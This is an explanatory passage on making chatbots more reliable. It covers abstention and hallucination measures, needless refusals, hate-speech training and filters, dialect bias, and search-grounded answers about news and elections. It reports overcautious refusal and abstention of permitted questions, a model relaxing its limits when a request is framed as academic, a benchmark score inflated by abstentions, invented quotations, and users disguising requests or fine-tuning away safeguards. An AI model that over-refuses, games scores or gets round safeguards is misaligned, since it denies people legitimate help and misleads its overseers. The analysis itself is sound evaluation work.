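
Later models suggest that the rewards caused the rise, not reasoning itself. Chen and colleagues trained their model to reason at length and still made its answers more factual. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, abstained on most of the SimpleQA questions that o4-mini had got wrong by guessing. By late 2026 the hallucination rates of leading models on AA-Omniscience ranged from 4% to 69%, so a strong model can be prone either to guessing or to abstaining.

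### Asking the same question several times

A company that rents a finished model usually can't retrain it in these ways, but it can estimate how uncertain an answer is from the model's output. The simplest way is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers, because a guessed date, for example, tends to change between attempts.

Comparing the exact words would be too strict, because "1974" and "It opened in 1974" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect invented answers, solves this by first grouping answers with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

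H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose the software asks the chatbot ten times when the Mill Road mosque opened. If all ten answers mean 1974, H is 0. If five mean 1974, three mean 1911 and two mean 1968, H is about 1.03. The software shows an answer only when H is below a limit the builder chose.

This measures whether the answers agree, not whether they are true. If an old directory in the training text gave 1911 and the model repeats that date ten times, H is again 0 and the wrong answer passes. Terven and colleagues point out that consistent errors can pass any check based on agreement. Popular myths and outdated facts are especially likely to cause consistent errors because the training text repeats them often.

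Fine-tuning can make majority voting less useful as a check. Wei and colleagues drew many answers to each question and took the most common one. With the original Llama model, errors fell steadily as they drew more answers. Voting helped much less after fine-tuning that rewarded only accuracy.

The software can instead ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Terven and colleagues did this for their confidence filter and found that the raw estimates were far too high. When they required a chance of at least 65% or 85%, the filter let through answers to 71% of the TriviaQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Adjusting the estimates using 500 questions with known answers reduced the error rate to 23%, but also reduced the share of questions answered to 20%.

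### A circuit for answering or abstaining

Signals of uncertainty also exist inside the network before it has written a word. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for them in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with and without an answer. Just before the reply starts, they compared the model's scores for two tokens: the most likely one to begin an answer and the most likely one to begin an abstention. They call the difference between these scores the margin, and its sign matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

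A network of this kind adds up the outputs of its components, so the researchers could split the margin into a contribution from each one. To find the important components, they attached an adjustable dial to each and tuned the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They did this first under pressure to turn every dial up, then under pressure to turn every dial down. The important components were those whose dials resisted the pressure, about 5% of the total in a typical model.

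The components that push the network towards answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that push it towards abstaining mostly act near the end and are often too weak to reverse the earlier push. On 27% of the unanswerable questions, the margin between answering and abstaining still favoured an answer. This failure differs from missing knowledge because the network does contain a signal that the question has no answer.

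Turning up the abstaining components cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the contributions of all the important components made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone. It also cut needless abstention to 12.7%.

Semantic entropy did little better than chance on the same questions. A model's answers can agree because it makes the same false assumption every time.

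The circuit has narrow uses so far. The researchers studied only false answers to questions that have no answer, so their results don't apply to errors such as a wrong birthday or an outdated opening time. Reading the contributions also requires access to the inside of the network, which companies that rent out models rarely provide. A classifier trained against an answer key is more likely to catch consistent factual errors, because it can learn which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong. Terven and colleagues' selector was trained this way but still failed on unfamiliar questions. Where neither method works, somebody has to compare the answer with a source.

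### The cost of too much caution

A model can avoid errors by declining every question, so the harder test is whether it declines the ones it would get wrong. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured this by having the model guess at every question it had declined. GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of questions about obscure subjects, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to write "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% and got 22% of those wrong. But its later guesses showed that it had withheld more than half of the right answers it could have given. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

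A longer prompt did better. It asked for a confidence estimate, stated the points for each outcome and listed some principles of honesty. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers, but 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. Ranking the answers by stated confidence and showing the same number from the top of the list gave a slightly lower error rate, 32%.

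A chatbot that refuses to give a long answer also withholds the parts it would have gotten right. Luo and colleagues found that training Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its score from 65.6 to 30.2 on a scale that combines the number of supported claims with their share of all claims. Training it instead on examples that label each step of the reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and leave the unreliable material out of the final answer, raised the score to 69.1. The tourist office's chatbot, if trained this way, could describe the mosque's history and leave out an opening year it had labeled unreliable.

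Some published gains arise because a model declines more questions and the measure leaves those questions out. Amatya and colleagues examined KnowRL, a training method that gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under that rule, a model does best on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above two-thirds. The released model declined most of the SimpleQA questions, and its score rose largely because those questions weren't counted. A model trained with another method, FAITH, on short quiz answers replied to requests for a biography with a single word. FLAME made biographies more accurate, but a judge preferred its answers to those of an ordinarily trained model only 38% of the time, compared with the 51% its developers had published.

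An abstention is more useful if it explains what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to do this by rewarding it for explanations. When a question can't be answered, the model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. If the question can be answered, it loses a point for saying "I don't know" but none for a wrong answer. For example, if a problem requires computing x² + y but doesn't define y, the model gets the full point only if it writes that y is missing. Similarly, if a visitor asks a tourist office's chatbot when "the mosque" is open and the town has two, the chatbot could ask which one they mean instead of guessing or refusing to answer.

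## Training against hateful answers and filtering the output

Training a chatbot not to give hateful answers has the same difficulty as training it to admit ignorance, because it could avoid every bad answer by declining every question. Developers have to reduce hateful answers without making the model decline harmless requests just because they touch on a sensitive subject.

### From a written policy to a reward

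If a historian asks a chatbot to summarise Nazi propaganda about Jews, an accurate summary has to repeat hateful claims. A rule against "hateful content" therefore doesn't make clear whether the chatbot should write the summary.

The developer starts by writing a policy. It might allow descriptions of hateful claims, with short quotations, but ban new text that argues for them. The developer also has to decide whether the user's reason for asking matters. A chatbot can't check anyone's profession, so a policy that allows such descriptions only for historians in practice allows them for anyone who claims to be one.

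Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on example answers that follow the policy, written by people or another model. A good answer to the historian would attribute the claims to the people who made them, explain what the propaganda was for and state that the claims were false. The examples should also include refusals, such as when someone asks for a new leaflet in the same style.

The model then writes several answers, and a rater compares them with the policy. One answer might refuse, another might give an attributed summary, and a third might be a stirring speech in the voice of a Nazi propagandist. The rater has to recognise that the speech breaks the policy, even though it contains much of the same information as the summary. The rater also has to mark down the refusal, which is inoffensive but doesn't answer a legitimate request.

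The rater can be a person or a language model with the policy in its context window. Reward models are often language models too. Cui and colleagues note that OpenAI built one from GPT-3 and DeepMind one from its model Gopher.

The last step is reward training. One simple reward multiplies a score for following the policy (1 or 0) by a score for helpfulness. If the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness, the summary 0.9 and the speech 0.8, their rewards are 0.1, 0.9 and 0, because only the speech breaks the policy. Without the helpfulness score, the refusal and the summary would both get 1. The model would have no reason to prefer the summary, and refusing would be safer because it is less likely to break the policy.

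OpenAI changed its training along these lines for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the policy allowed the request. This worked for openly malicious requests but was unreliable when the user's intent was unclear. The newer method, safe completion, applies the policy to the answer instead of the request and rewards the model for being as helpful as the policy permits. The model has less need to guess whether the user is a historian or a neo-Nazi, because the attributed summary is acceptable for both.

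The model still has to recognise when a request for a summary turns into a request for propaganda, which may happen several turns later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes this problem in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. In tests on violent extremism, the model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist after the user called the request academic or historical. Reviewers also found that it sometimes helped before the user's purpose was clear, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

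### Violations and needless refusals

Anthropic's card reports both kinds of error. The company tested its models with single requests, some harmful and others merely sensitive, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. It ran the tests through the API (the connection that builders rent) without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt of claude.ai, its chatbot site. The table shows the card's rates of harmless responses converted into rates of violations.

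| Model | Violations, API | Violations, claude.ai | Needless refusals, API | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

These rates cover more than hate. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs, and the grading was deliberately strict. But the system prompt matters to any builder. With claude.ai's safety instructions, Fable 5.1 produced less than a tenth as many violations as it did without them. A tourist office that rents the model through the API doesn't get those instructions and would need to write its own.

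The instructions also make the chatbot refuse some harmless requests. If a chatbot received 100,000 sensitive requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the instructions would prevent about 49 violations and cause about 337 needless refusals at the rates in the table. That is a good trade if the violations are racist tirades, but it may not be if they are slightly too detailed answers about drugs.

OpenAI publishes a separate score for hate, which is the share of a model's answers that stay within the company's policy. It tests models on conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly, and without the filters that protect its finished products, so the scores are much worse than they would be in ordinary use. When GPT-5 came out, its fast version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on hate combined with threats. OpenAI noted that o4-mini performed similarly, scoring 0.724, which means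 that more than a quarter of its answers broke the policy.

Later scores have gone up and down. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the hate score rises from 0.808 for GPT-5.1's reasoning version to 0.943 for GPT-5.4's, then drops to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. The same model can also get very different scores in different cards, as the "Instant" models show:

| Model | GPT-5.2 card | GPT-5.5 Instant card | August 2026 card |
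|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.897 | 0.923 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.802 | 0.852 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | 0.827 | 1.000 |

In OpenAI's own card for GPT-5.5 Instant, about one answer in six broke the policy on hate. About three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, gave the same model a perfect score. Model updates can't explain the difference, because the August card lists updated versions separately, so the test or its grader must have changed. The card warns that its scores shouldn't be compared with those in earlier cards.

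The August test may also be small. Its other hate scores are 0.982 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.965 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, exactly what one and two failures in 57 conversations would give, respectively. If the set is that small, a model with a perfect score could still fail in about 5% of conversations of this kind.

OpenAI's newer model seems to have improved on both errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. It also adds fewer excessive or judgemental warnings. A count of refusals would miss this improvement, because an older model might give the historian the summary but add a needless warning.

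In all of these tests, developers judged their models against their own policies. Outside tests can use a different standard. The Anti-Defamation League's AI Index, for example, also penalised models for failing to challenge a hateful claim, which a company's policy may not require.

### Prejudice that training can hide

The tests described so far check for openly hateful answers. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues published evidence in *Nature* that models could pass such tests and still be biased against people because of their dialect. They adapted a method from research on spoken language, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and rate the speakers' character. In the adapted method, called matched-guise probing, researchers give a model a tweet in African American English or Standard American English and have it supply a trait for the person who would write it. Even when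 the two tweets had the same meaning, the models linked African American English with more negative traits, such as "dirty" and "lazy".

The same models described African Americans more positively when the prompt mentioned race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the gap between these descriptions and the judgements the models made from dialect was especially wide in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The training had changed their answers about a named group but not those judgements. Larger models did no better, and in predictions about employment and crime, feedback and size sometimes made the bias worse.

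Ordinary safety ratings are unlikely to reveal this problem, because the prejudice appears only when somebody compares the model's answers to the same message in two dialects. A rater who reads only "this applicant seems careless" sees nothing hateful, and cannot know that the model would have written "relaxed" if the message had been in Standard English.

The rating process can add to the bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models scored equivalent texts in African American English and the mainstream English of white Americans. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American English and frequently gave it lower scores. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American English. A developer who trains a chatbot with such a reward model rewards the chatbot for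 moving away from African American English.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a finer scale. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a Standard English translation by a paid worker. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, laziness and politeness. The models rated some tweets separately and others side by side with their translations.

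To measure the bias on each trait, the researchers used Cohen's d:

d = average difference between the paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences

If Standard English tweets score 0.3 points higher for intelligence on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 0.5. The researchers also looked at the probability the model gave each possible rating. A model can rate both tweets 2 for laziness but give the African American English tweet a higher chance of a 4, and a comparison of final ratings would miss that.

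The models generally gave African American English the worse ratings, and the gap grew when they received the two tweets together. Employers who use a model to shortlist applicants want it to compare them, so a builder who tests one message at a time could underestimate the bias.

Kondapally and colleagues found that the bias became worse when the prompt stated each tweet's dialect, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable answers when the prompt mentioned race. Safety training may cover the names of racial groups but not the names of dialects, which could explain the difference. The tasks also differed, since Kondapally and colleagues asked about the tweet and Hofmann and colleagues asked about its author. The evidence that models judge dialects unequally is therefore stronger than the evidence that safety training reliably hides this bias when the prompt names a race or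 dialect.

The tweets have a weakness too, because the paid workers who translated them may also have made them more formal, which could account for some of the difference in "sophistication". Formality is a weaker explanation for the results in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which tested ten models on adjectives relevant to housing. The models gave more negative associations to African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than to Standard American English with the same meaning, and the stereotypes differed between the two. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige in Nigeria than Pidgin, sometimes did better than Standard American English. The models were evidently responding to a dialect's social standing as well as its distance from Standard American English.

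Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning a model to give both versions of each tweet the rating it had given the Standard English version. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement wasn't consistent in side-by-side comparisons. Instructions in the prompt often helped as well, but the results varied from run to run.

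A builder can test for this bias without special tools. The tourist office could rewrite its 20 most common questions in the dialects its visitors use and compare the answers for accuracy, length and politeness. If the chatbot also ranks people, such as applicants for a guide job, the test should include rankings.

### Checking the request and the draft

Because training leaves some hateful answers, many systems also use a filter. It can read the user's request, the draft answer or both.

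A classifier that checks only the request can stop a bad answer before the model spends any computation on it, but it has to predict what the model would write and may block a historian's legitimate question. A classifier that checks only the draft answer can let through "Yes, I completely agree" in reply to a hateful remark. Checking the request and draft together avoids both mistakes, but it takes more computation and requires training examples of whole exchanges.

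An ordinary classifier learns what counts as hate from labelled examples, so changing the policy means collecting new labels and retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take a written policy along with the text to be classified, so a builder can change the rules by editing the policy. For instance, the tourist office could allow quoted graffiti in answers about the mosque's history and ban it elsewhere.

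If the classifier doesn't flag the draft, the system sends it to the user. If the classifier does flag it, the system can block the draft, ask the model to rewrite it, or get an answer from a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it sent flagged requests on subjects such as cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes affected harmless requests. These filters don't target hate, but the design would suit a hate filter because users whose harmless requests are flagged still get an answer.

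### Why most blocked answers are harmless

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is hateful, and a filter catches 95% of hateful answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million answers would include 100 hateful ones and 999,900 harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter reduces hateful answers from 100 to 5. But fewer than 1% of the answers it flags are hateful, because harmless answers are so much more common. To make half of the flagged answers hateful, the builder would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

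If the tourist office's chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day, the filter would stop about one hateful answer every ten days and block ten harmless ones every day. On a public platform where one answer in 100 is hateful, the same filter would flag 9,500 hateful answers and 9,900 harmless ones per million answers. So a filter that works well during an attack by hostile users may block mostly harmless answers the rest of the time.

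The builder can change the filter's threshold. Suppose a less sensitive setting catches 80% of hateful answers and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million answers, it misses 15 more hateful ones than the stricter setting and flags about 9,000 fewer harmless ones. The stricter setting flags about 600 extra harmless answers for each extra hateful one it catches. That may be acceptable if the system rewrites flagged answers, but probably not if it replaces them with an error message.

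Adding a second check can work better than moving the threshold. The system could send only the flagged drafts, about 1% of the total, to a slower, more accurate classifier. If that classifier confirms 95% of the hateful drafts and clears 98% of the harmless ones, the system blocks about 90 hateful answers and 200 harmless ones, and misses ten hateful answers instead of five. These figures assume that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both treat "gay" as a bad word, the second will clear few of the harmless drafts that the first flagged for containing it.

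### Where training and filters are weaker

Classifiers wrongly flag some dialect and some harmless sentences about minorities, so false alarms affect some users more than others. Suppose a tenth of conversations are about gay life in the town, and a filter wrongly flags 5.5% of answers in those conversations and 0.5% of answers elsewhere. Its overall false-alarm rate is only 1%, but more than half of the harmless answers it blocks are in that tenth, so a filter meant to protect gay visitors can leave them with a worse chatbot. To avoid this, the builder needs to measure the false-alarm rate separately for each group and should give it as much weight as the rate of missed abuse.

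Performance in other languages is harder to judge from published figures, which often combine several languages. Fable 5.1's violation rate of 0.47% on claude.ai covers seven languages. If Anthropic used the same number of prompts in each language and all the violations were in one, the rate for that language would be about 3.3%. Nothing suggests that the violations were that concentrated, but the average doesn't rule it out. In its report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI includes an initial multilingual test of the models as chatbots, although it recommends using them only as classifiers. A classifier is likely to be weaker in a language with few labelled examples, so a builder needs test sentences written by native speakers, because translated English insults don't cover the insults specific to each language.

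Coded terms are hard to filter in any language. A filter searching for slurs would have found none in Grok's antisemitic phrase "every damn time". A classifier that uses a written policy can check for a new code as soon as someone adds it to the policy, but somebody first has to know what the code means. The policy also has to describe the context, or the filter will block people who use the same words innocently. Some users also disguise their requests to get past the training and the filter.

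Users of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, can remove these protections. They can leave out the filter, which is separate software, and weaken the model's safety training by fine-tuning it on hateful text. OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots because it couldn't stop people from using them that way. Fine-tuning can also weaken the protections by accident. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, further training on harmless mathematics weakened a model's refusals, and training on bad advice can lead to emergent misalignment. Anyone who fine-tunes a model, even for an unrelated purpose, should test it again for hateful answers.

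### Whose rules the model follows

Many people object, with some reason, that this training imposes the developer's politics on everyone who uses the chatbot. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether a harsh criticism of a religion attacks its members, or whether a joke about immigrants is demeaning. Voters in the same country disagree about these questions, and a few companies' chatbots reach more than a billion people. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI safety as "a contextual and plural concept" that depends partly on local laws and cultural norms.

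Leaving out this training wouldn't make a chatbot neutral. A base model reproduces the attitudes in the web text it was trained on, including abusive ones, and a reward model trained only on people's general preferences can still penalise a dialect. xAI's instructions that Grok should not fear offending people were also a political choice. The practical question is therefore which rules to adopt and who can check them.

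A developer can answer part of the objection by separating opinions from attacks. The chatbot could then set out the case for much lower immigration but wouldn't call immigrants vermin. This doesn't settle every dispute. Disagreement over whether anti-Zionism is a form of antisemitism, for example, is partly about which statements count as attacks.

Outsiders can also test whether a developer applies its rules evenly by sending pairs of requests that differ only in the group or party they mention, such as jokes about Christians and about Muslims, and comparing the refusals. Anthropic includes a test of political even-handedness in its card. Uneven refusals would be good evidence of bias, but similar refusals wouldn't show that the policy is fair, since a policy can be equally restrictive towards everyone.

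Another approach is to let the operator choose the policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. A museum could then permit long extracts from Nazi propaganda, while a children's homework service could permit only short descriptions. This shifts some power from the model's developer to operators, some of whom will choose badly. Publishing the policy lets users see whose rules apply and researchers test whether the chatbot follows them.

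## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software fetches a current page before the model answers. The chatbot can then use recent information that fine-tuning and output filters can't supply, such as a change to a mosque's visiting hours last week. The large chatbots now search the web this way, and the tourist office's chatbot would search the office's own pages. Researchers who graded chatbots' answers about news and elections in 2025 and 2026 still found many errors, some of which came from the search itself.

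### From question to cited answer

The builder first chooses when the software searches. It can search for every message, which is wasteful for messages like "thanks", or it can let the model decide. If the model doesn't search when it should, it answers from memory. The usual sign of this is a confident answer with no citations.

Next, the model writes a search query. If a visitor follows up with "What about Saturday?", the model has to take the mosque and the town from earlier in the conversation and write something like "Mill Road mosque visiting hours 2026" plus the town's name. If it leaves out the town, the search may return a mosque on a Mill Road somewhere else, and the answer will be well sourced but about the wrong mosque.

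The search system then ranks the documents. Keyword search counts shared words. It works well for names and reference numbers but can miss a page headed "Guided tours" when the query says "visiting". Embedding search turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It scores a document by the cosine of the angle between its list, d, and the query's list, q:

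similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 usually means the texts are unrelated. This method would find the guided tours. But last year's page and this year's mean almost the same thing and get almost the same score, so the software has to check the dates separately.

Whole documents are often too long, so the software cuts them into passages and keeps only the best few. Short passages match queries more precisely, but a cut can separate a table of hours from its heading, "During Ramadan only". Keeping more passages makes the software more likely to include the right one, but it may also include others that mislead the model. When ranking or cutting fails, the right page never reaches the context window, even though it exists. Builders can't detect this from the answer alone, so they need a log of what the software retrieved.

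The software gives the model the chosen passages, ideally with a title, date and address for each. If two timetables have no dates, the model has no way to identify the current one. The builder must also decide how strictly the model has to keep to the passages. A strict model will decline some questions it could have answered, while a looser one may fill gaps from memory, adding details that appear in none of the passages.

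Finally, the system attaches citations. The model can write them while generating the answer, or separate software can match finished sentences to passages. Either way, a citation can lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence, and a reader finds out only by opening the link.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the software finds the right document for 90% of questions, the document is correct 97% of the time, and the model uses it faithfully 95% of the time. If these rates are independent, the share of answers that rest on a sound chain is:

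0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83

The other 17% won't all be wrong, because the model may know the answer anyway or abstain. Perfect faithfulness would raise the 83% to about 87%, and perfect search would raise it to about 92%, so this builder should improve search first.

The assumption of independence makes little difference here. If every failure fell on a different question, 18% of answers would have a broken chain. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 10% would. So between 82% and 90% of answers are sound.

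The number of facts in an answer matters more. A visitor may ask when the mosque opens, how to book and what to wear. If each fact needs its own search and each chain has an 83% chance of being sound, all three will be sound only about 57% of the time.

### News answers in 18 countries

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of chatbots' news answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", in May and June 2025. They asked in 14 languages and told each chatbot to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers.

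They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing affected 31%, inaccuracy 20% and missing context 14%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the others. Its problems were mostly with sourcing, and all four chatbots had similar rates of inaccuracy, at 18–22%.

Answers about news stories that were still changing had the most problems. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

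Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three quotations. It apparently invented two, and in the third it changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The first test used paid versions of some of the chatbots and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 study for its error rates. Newer models have come out since the study, so it is now a better guide to the kinds of error chatbots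 make than to how common those errors are.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

American voting rules differ between states and change often, which makes them a hard test of retrieval. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the research organisation the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examines 2,400 answers collected from six chatbots in June 2026, with web search available. For each of ten states, the researchers asked 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions about disputed or false claims, in both English and Spanish.

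In English, 71% of answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the rest left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate.

GPT-5.5 did best in English with 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered only 150 of these questions in English, one time per question, so chance could explain the gap between the top two but is very unlikely to explain their lead over the rest.

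Many errors came from recent changes in the law. Arizona voters normally have five business days to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot, but for the 2026 elections they have five calendar days. Five of the six models gave the old rule. Models also did worse on details that a question didn't ask about directly. In Utah, a postal ballot should include a four-digit identification number, but officials can check the signature if the number is missing. Models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers to questions about this rule, but in only 4 of the 9 answers to other questions that brought up the number. This is probably because the search query follows the main question and returns little about side issues.

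*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a much larger study, covering 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Gardner founded Innovating for the Public Good, the American research group that commissioned the study. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions contained outdated or false information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32% of attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

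States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports far lower error rates. In late 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. In a second round in early 2026, the researchers found no factual errors in 402 responses. But during that round Google began replacing its written answers with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. Accurate answers could also be incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

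Chatbots did worse when they had to combine several facts for one voter. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* examined 3,000 chatbot-written voter guides. The chatbot failed to find the congressional district for 48% of addresses, and 22% of the districts it did find were wrong, so about 41% of addresses got the right one. One guide for a Missouri voter included a Senate race that wasn't taking place.

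### False stories in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating the claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a share of more than 28% in January 2026.

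The first of those changes coincided with the spread of live web search. According to NewsGuard figures quoted by BBC/EBU, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later. If every other answer either repeated or corrected the claim, corrections rose by about 14 percentage points, from 51% to 65%, and falsehoods rose by about 17. The models and the claims had also changed, so web search may not explain the whole difference.

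Newer results are mixed. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did well, but some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, chatbots rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of answers to the leading questions in English and endorsed it in about 1%.

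Full Fact got worse results in August 2026 with newer material, including AI-generated images, claims about wars and stories of royal fall-outs. Several models gave misinformation even though Full Fact had published articles on the claims. A published correction helps only if the search finds it and ranks it above the pages that repeat the claim. Old election conspiracy theories are easier for chatbots because fact-checkers have been writing about them for years. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models about a vaguer charge with less coverage, the collection of other people's ballots in North Carolina, five failed to reject it.

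### Why the rates differ

These studies count different things as failures. The table also includes a study by Forum AI, which asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Study | Answers | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC/EBU | News, 2025 | Any significant problem | 45% |
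| BBC/EBU | News, 2025 | Significant inaccuracy | 20% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in English, June 2026 | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Voting rules in English, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| States United | Voting and candidates, early 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
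| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | Elections, May 2026 | At least one factual error | 36% |
| NewsGuard | False claims in the news, January 2026 | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |

The two studies that counted outdated or inaccurate answers about voting rules found similar overall rates, 12% and 13.9%. Their results for individual chatbots differ more, perhaps because they tested different versions or settings. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reached five of its six models through the developer interface, which may lack the election safeguards in the public apps. It also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its rates are probably higher than a national average would be.

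Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim is right 98% of the time, an answer with 20 independent claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Most individual claims can therefore still be true even with a rate like Forum AI's 36%.

In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI describes its preparations for the vote and promises to display voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, and live counts from the Associated Press. This addresses the problem the studies found, because a maintained database is easier to keep current than thousands of web pages, though OpenAI wasn't responding to the studies. The June tests may have come too early to show the benefit. Google's reasons for switching to lists of links are less clear. When States United asked Google's AI why the company switched, the answer included accuracy, publishers'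 concerns and making search more profitable, but this is weak evidence because the answer may be a guess.

### How much search helps

The clearest way to test whether search helps is to give one model the same questions with search on and off. These field studies can't provide that comparison, because they tested chatbots much as the public uses them. The closest figure comes from de la Fuente and colleagues, who found that about 63% of answers to ordinary questions, across both languages, were accurate and complete. Among answers without citations, where the model had probably not searched, only a third were complete. This doesn't show that searching would have closed the gap, because the models chose when to search and may have done so more for some kinds of question than others.

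A builder can cheaply test whether search helps by asking a chatbot the same questions with and without it. Suppose the tourist office does this with 500 real questions, and search corrects 90 wrong answers but spoils 20 right ones. Accuracy rises by 14 percentage points. The 20 spoiled answers deserve the closest reading because they show which pages led the model to wrong answers.

### Bad, planted and conflicting pages

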